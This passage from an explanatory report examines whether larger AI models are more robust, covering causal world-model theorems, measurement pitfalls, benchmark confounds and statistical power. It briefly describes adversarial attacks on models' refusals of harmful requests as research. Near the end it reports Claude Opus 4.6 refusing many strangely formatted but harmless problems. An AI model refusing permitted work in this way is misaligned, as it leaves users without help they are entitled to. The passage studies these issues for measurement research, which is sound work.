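which is zero at $q=1/(2-2r)$, or about 71%. A perfect agent carries the umbrella below that value and leaves it above, so the observer can find the switching point by trying different values of $q$, and then calculate $r$.

The observer repeats this with the needle held up. If the agent switches at 71% again, it acts as if the needle has no effect on rain. An agent that had only learned that low needles precede rain would switch at different points and score lower. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between 68% and 75%, and the observer's estimate of $r$ lies between 26% and 33%. In larger problems, the observer starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes.

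Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions. But an agent can learn such a model only if its training data distinguish that model from the alternatives. For example, hospital records that omit how severe each case was could make a helpful drug look harmful, and neither a larger network nor more records of the same kind would correct that.

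### Objections to the theorem

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents don't receive a description of each intervention and have to notice changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must also have learned a causal model. The reply is correct, but it means that fewer agents will meet the theorem's condition. For example, an agent in the umbrella problem that sees and hears nothing can't adapt at all.

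The post's other objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not contain a separate part that represents or uses that model. The result also depends on which variables the observer chooses. The post suggests treating a language model as the agent, describing interventions on diet or blood pressure in words, and reconstructing the causal beliefs that its answers imply. This would be a useful measurement, though it wouldn't show how the model arrives at its answers.

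The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which rules out most robots and software agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A sequel replaces changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a fixed environment that can reach goals of up to $n$ steps, with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. They proved that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ with

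$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method again looks for a switching point. The agent must commit in advance to one of two goals, either getting a certain result from an action at most $k$ times in $n$ attempts or getting it more than $k$ times. If the result occurs 30% of the time, a good agent facing 50 attempts switches goals when $k$ is near 15.

For a result with a probability of 50% and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps and 0.03 if it can handle 501. For a result that occurs once in a thousand attempts, the error at 501 steps is at most 0.002, which is twice the probability itself. Such an agent might not have learned that the result can happen, so competence at long tasks doesn't guarantee knowledge of rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

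In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the theorem's condition because they failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in simple environments.

Reaching new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If a machine's temperature and pressure always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other, until someone holds one of them fixed.

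*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the sequel's assumptions. The agent may act partly at random and needs to do well only on average across the test goals. If it sees only part of its environment, its memory must still distinguish past events that lead to clearly different predictions. Nayebi also showed that even perfect performance reveals only the effects of interventions. It generally doesn't determine counterfactuals, for the same reason that recovery rates can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug.

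### If both theorems hold

A model that fitted noisy data smoothly and also adapted to every intervention would need both a minimum number of parameters and an approximate causal model. This doesn't connect size to causal knowledge, because only the law of robustness involves the number of parameters. A small network could hold the few probabilities in the umbrella problem. A more complicated environment takes more numbers to describe, so larger models could plausibly do better there, but neither theorem covers this.

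The theorems also concern different kinds of robustness. Smoothness protects a model against small changes to its input that don't change the right answer. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to tasks where the best decision rule changes with the environment. A model can therefore learn to ignore typos and stray quotation marks without any causal knowledge.

Current models often have much higher regret than the causal theorem allows. GPT-6 Astra repaired only about half of the faulty systems in ACED-Bench, so the theorem implies little about what the model had learned about those systems. The theorem does imply that an agent without an approximate causal model must do badly under some intervention, but the agent may never encounter that intervention in use.

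## Why is the link to scale still unclear?

Studies of scale and robustness disagree partly because they use different measures. Few separate the effect of model size from the effects of everything else that changes with it, and many use too few test questions to detect a modest effect. Any of these problems can create a false trend or hide a real one.

### Points, shares and errors

Suppose altering some questions lowers a small model's accuracy from 40% to 32% and a large model's from 90% to 78%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

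| Measure | Small model | Large model | Which held up better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 8 | 12 | Small |
| Share of accuracy lost | 20% | 13% | Large |
| Share of accuracy above guessing lost | 53% | 18% | Large |
| Increase in errors | 13% | 120% | Small |

All four calculations are correct, but each assumes something different about what equal robustness means. If the alteration made any model fail one in ten of the problems it would otherwise solve, accuracy would fall from 40% to 36% and from 90% to 81%. Both models would lose the same share of their accuracy, but the large one would lose more than twice as many points. If the alteration instead halved the odds of a right answer, accuracy would fall from 40% to 25% and from 90% to 82%, so the large model would lose fewer points and a much smaller share. A share that shrinks with size is therefore evidence of extra robustness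 under the first assumption, but under the second it is expected even if the models are equally robust. Plotting many models, as Taori and colleagues did for image recognition, can show which assumption fits better, but comparing two models can't.

The large model is still the better choice for altered questions, but staff hired to correct its mistakes will have more than twice as much work as planned (last row).

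Measures also differ in whether they count answers that change from wrong to right. A drop in accuracy, whether given in points or as a share of accuracy, is a net figure, so these gains offset answers that change from right to wrong. The attack success rate and the failure rate in the Putnam test count only the losses, which is partly why the Putnam failure rate was so much larger than the drop in overall accuracy.

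When two models start from the same accuracy, the four measures in the table always agree on which one held up better. One advantage of the simple tasks that Howe and colleagues chose for their attacks is that small and large models start from nearly the same accuracy. Even in their weakest training runs, the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly before any attack, and the largest classified 99%.

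### One pair of models, several verdicts

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested models that write Python programs. They altered each prompt in more than 30 ways, such as adding typos to the task description, renaming the function, or rewriting one kind of loop as another. They made five random versions of each alteration and grouped the alterations into four categories. For each category, a model got credit for a problem only if it solved every version.

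The table compares two CodeGen models, with 2 and 16 billion parameters, averaged over the four categories and two sets of problems.

| | 2B | 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 35% | 46% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 17.4% | 21.7% |
| Points lost | 18 | 24 |
| Share of accuracy lost | 50% | 51% |
| Problems whose result changed | 27.9% | 35.9% |

The larger model solved more problems in every version, so by worst-case accuracy it was more robust. Its accuracy fell by more points than the smaller model's, but by almost exactly the same proportion. The last row counts changes in both directions, including problems that a model first got wrong and then solved in at least one altered version. Wang and colleagues took the increase in that row as a sign that larger models may overfit, or learn patterns from their training data that don't hold elsewhere. Most of the increase can be explained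 more simply by the larger model having more right answers to lose.

Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions the researchers make. The category for task descriptions has ten kinds of alteration with five versions each, or 50 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would solve all 50 only 36% of the time. *CodeFort* (2024), which uses the same benchmark to test ways of training CodeGen models, takes the worst of ten versions of each alteration instead of five. More versions give a model more chances to fail, so the losses in the two papers aren't comparable, even for the same model.

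### What else changes with size

Larger and newer models usually differ from smaller and older ones in their data, their later training and how much they reason before answering. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, includes figures from Kaplan's article on Anthropic's models that indicate how much these differences can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on the index (137 against 149). Reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't reflect, probably explains much of the difference. So if a study found Claude 3.7 Sonnet more robust than 3.5, more pretraining probably wouldn't be the reason.

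Total training compute is also an imperfect guide. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms. He added that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes training after pretraining. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

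The timing of progress makes the effect of scale harder to isolate. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models' capability scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models spread. A study that compares models from before and after that date is therefore comparing models that differ in how they were built as well as in size.

Researchers also can't simply subtract the effect of better methods, because that effect may depend on model size. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his invented figures, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If methods that improve robustness behave in the same way,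 they could appear nearly useless in an experiment on small models. Designs like this also make "size" ambiguous, since a model such as Mistral Large has far more parameters in total than it uses for any one token.

Developers often train small models on text written by larger ones, a form of distillation, and this can also hide an effect of size. Howe and colleagues found that robustness varied less with size among Qwen2.5 models than among Pythia models. This is partly because they tested a narrower range of Qwen2.5 sizes, but they suspect that Qwen2.5's training data, much of which came from larger models, also contributed. A small model trained on a large model's answers may have picked up some of the large model's robustness, in which case comparing the two will understate the effect of size.

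For many of the strongest models, researchers can't correct for size because developers seldom publish it. Some researchers guess, as Aravindan and Kejriwal did. Suppose a group of open models with about 10 billion parameters has a robustness score of 0.6 and a group of commercial models scores 1.0. If researchers guess that the commercial models have a trillion parameters, they will estimate that robustness rises by 0.2 for each tenfold increase in size. If the true figure is 100 billion, robustness rises by 0.4, so their estimate has the right direction but is half the true slope.

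### What a uniform family can and can't show

The Pythia family avoids most of these problems. Its ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens. If the larger models resist an attack better, the reason can't be different data or undisclosed later training.

Training compute still rises with size in the Pythia family, because a larger network uses more operations per token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the smallest model took about $2.5\times10^{19}$ operations to train and the largest about $2.2\times10^{22}$. Comparing the models can therefore show what happens when a larger network is trained on the same text, but it can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more compute.

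Because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of data, the smallest saw about 21,000 tokens for each parameter and the largest only 25. Developers often train larger models on more data, and Pythia doesn't show what the extra data adds. Its models are also much weaker than current ones and haven't been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, so a trend among them may not hold for models that have had this training.

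Luck also affects the results. Howe and colleagues repeated their own training on each classification task with at least three random seeds, which control things such as the order of the examples, so luck in this last stage matters less. But the family has only one pretrained model of each size. If the 6.7-billion-parameter model was fragile on spam by chance, repeating the later training wouldn't show that it was chance.

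### Too few questions and too few models

Small tests often can't distinguish a real drop in accuracy from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. If the original and altered questions are two separate sets, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 90% and 87%, the formula gives about 1,770 questions in each set.

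Pairing each question with its own altered version reduces this number, because a hard question is usually hard in both versions. What matters then is how many results change. If 5% of the answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the expression in square brackets becomes

$$0.05+0.02-(0.05-0.02)^2=0.0691,$$

and about 600 pairs are enough. With 100 pairs, a size that several studies of school mathematics used, the test would reliably detect only a drop of about 10 points. One team could test 100 pairs and report no significant effect, another could test 2,000 and report a clear one, and the true drop could be 3 points in both cases.

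A trend with model size is harder to detect than a single drop, because it is a difference between two drops. Suppose a small model loses 6 points and a large one loses 3, while 2% of each model's answers improve. A reliable comparison takes about 1,440 pairs if the two models fail on unrelated questions, and fewer if they tend to fail on the same ones.

ReCode includes a test far smaller than that, with 164 HumanEval problems whose descriptions were altered. In the worst case, the CodeGen models with 2, 6 and 16 billion parameters solved 20, 17 and 21 of them (12.2%, 10.4% and 12.8%). The 6-billion-parameter model therefore scored lower than the other two by only three and four problems.

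Large benchmarks can contain less information than their size suggests. The 9,622 questions in DROP, a reading test, concern only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in the results of Anthropic's models, the margin of error tripled, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The same applies to benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic, which contain altered versions of the same problem.

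Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, sampling ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce this variation, because that can change the score. For example, if a model's probability of answering correctly were spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test, the model would score 67% with normal sampling. At temperature zero it would score 75%, because it would always answer correctly where that probability is above one half.

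The number of models matters as much as the number of questions. If size had no effect, the scores of three models would still consistently rise or fall with size one time in three. With five models, this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Many comparisons within model families use three or four sizes.

Significance tests would catch some of these errors, but many researchers leave them out. Długosz and colleagues cite a review by Garces Arias and others, who found that the use of such tests in evaluations of generated text declined between 2022 and 2024.

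### Ceilings and floors

A test that is too easy can make large models look more robust than they are. Alterations mostly affect questions near the limit of what a model can do, and a fixed test has fewer of those for a stronger model. Suppose a small model solves 40 of a test's 100 questions with difficulty, while a large model solves 10 with difficulty and the rest easily. An alteration that makes each model fail a fifth of the questions it finds difficult lowers the small model's score by 8 points and the large model's by 2. The large model is more robust on that test, but it would also lose 8 points on a harder 100-question test where it solved 40 with difficulty, and people tend to give stronger models harder work.

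A test that is too hard can hide differences between models. Wang and colleagues tested models on half-written programs from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Accuracy ranged from 18% to 57% on the original programs, but every model's worst-case accuracy was between 0.4% and 3.8% after they altered the syntax. A floor on scores can also create a trend, as it did when Kostić and colleagues tested the effect of synonyms on MMLU.

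Researchers can adjust the difficulty of a test so that success rates are not all near 0% or 100%, as Howe and colleagues did by setting the strength of their attacks separately for each task. This makes differences between model sizes visible, but it prevents comparisons between tasks. For example, a lower success rate on spam than on film reviews might only mean that the attack on spam was weaker.

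### Leaked questions and refusals

When test questions leak into training data, a model can memorize answers to problems it can't solve. Suppose a small model can solve 70% of the problems in a test and has memorized the answers to 10% of them, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. It scores 73%. A larger model can solve 80% and has memorized half of the answers, so it scores 90%. Changing the numbers in the problems makes the memorized answers useless, and the scores fall to 70% and 80%. The larger model loses 10 points and the smaller one 3, although the new numbers didn't make the problems harder for either model.

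Rewording a question can instead make a model look more robust than it is. Because the right answer stays the same, a model that recognises the question can repeat a memorised answer and score about as well as before, even if it couldn't have solved the problem. Shortcuts that survive an alteration, such as the telltale phrases in CLadder, can also hide a weakness. Leakage tends to increase as a benchmark ages, so newer models may have been trained on more of its questions than older models were.

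Refusals make models harder to compare because researchers have to decide how to count them. In the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, they accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.6's lost accuracy. Suppose a large model refuses 40% of a set of strangely formatted problems and solves 90% of the rest, while a small model refuses none and solves 60%. If researchers count refusals as errors, the large model scores 54%, below the small model's 60%. If they exclude refusals, it scores 90%, which overstates its ability if the problems it refused were the hardest. Researchers can avoid this choice by reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

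In tests of harmful requests, refusing is the right response, so a model that refused everything, including harmless requests, would look perfectly robust. Attack success rates are also hard to compare across model sizes, because Howe and colleagues attacked each model only on the harmful requests it had already refused. Before any attack, the Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters refused 56% of the requests, and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 98%. The smaller model was therefore probably attacked mainly on the most blatant requests, which may also be the hardest to make a model answer. If so, the results understate how much more robust the larger model was.
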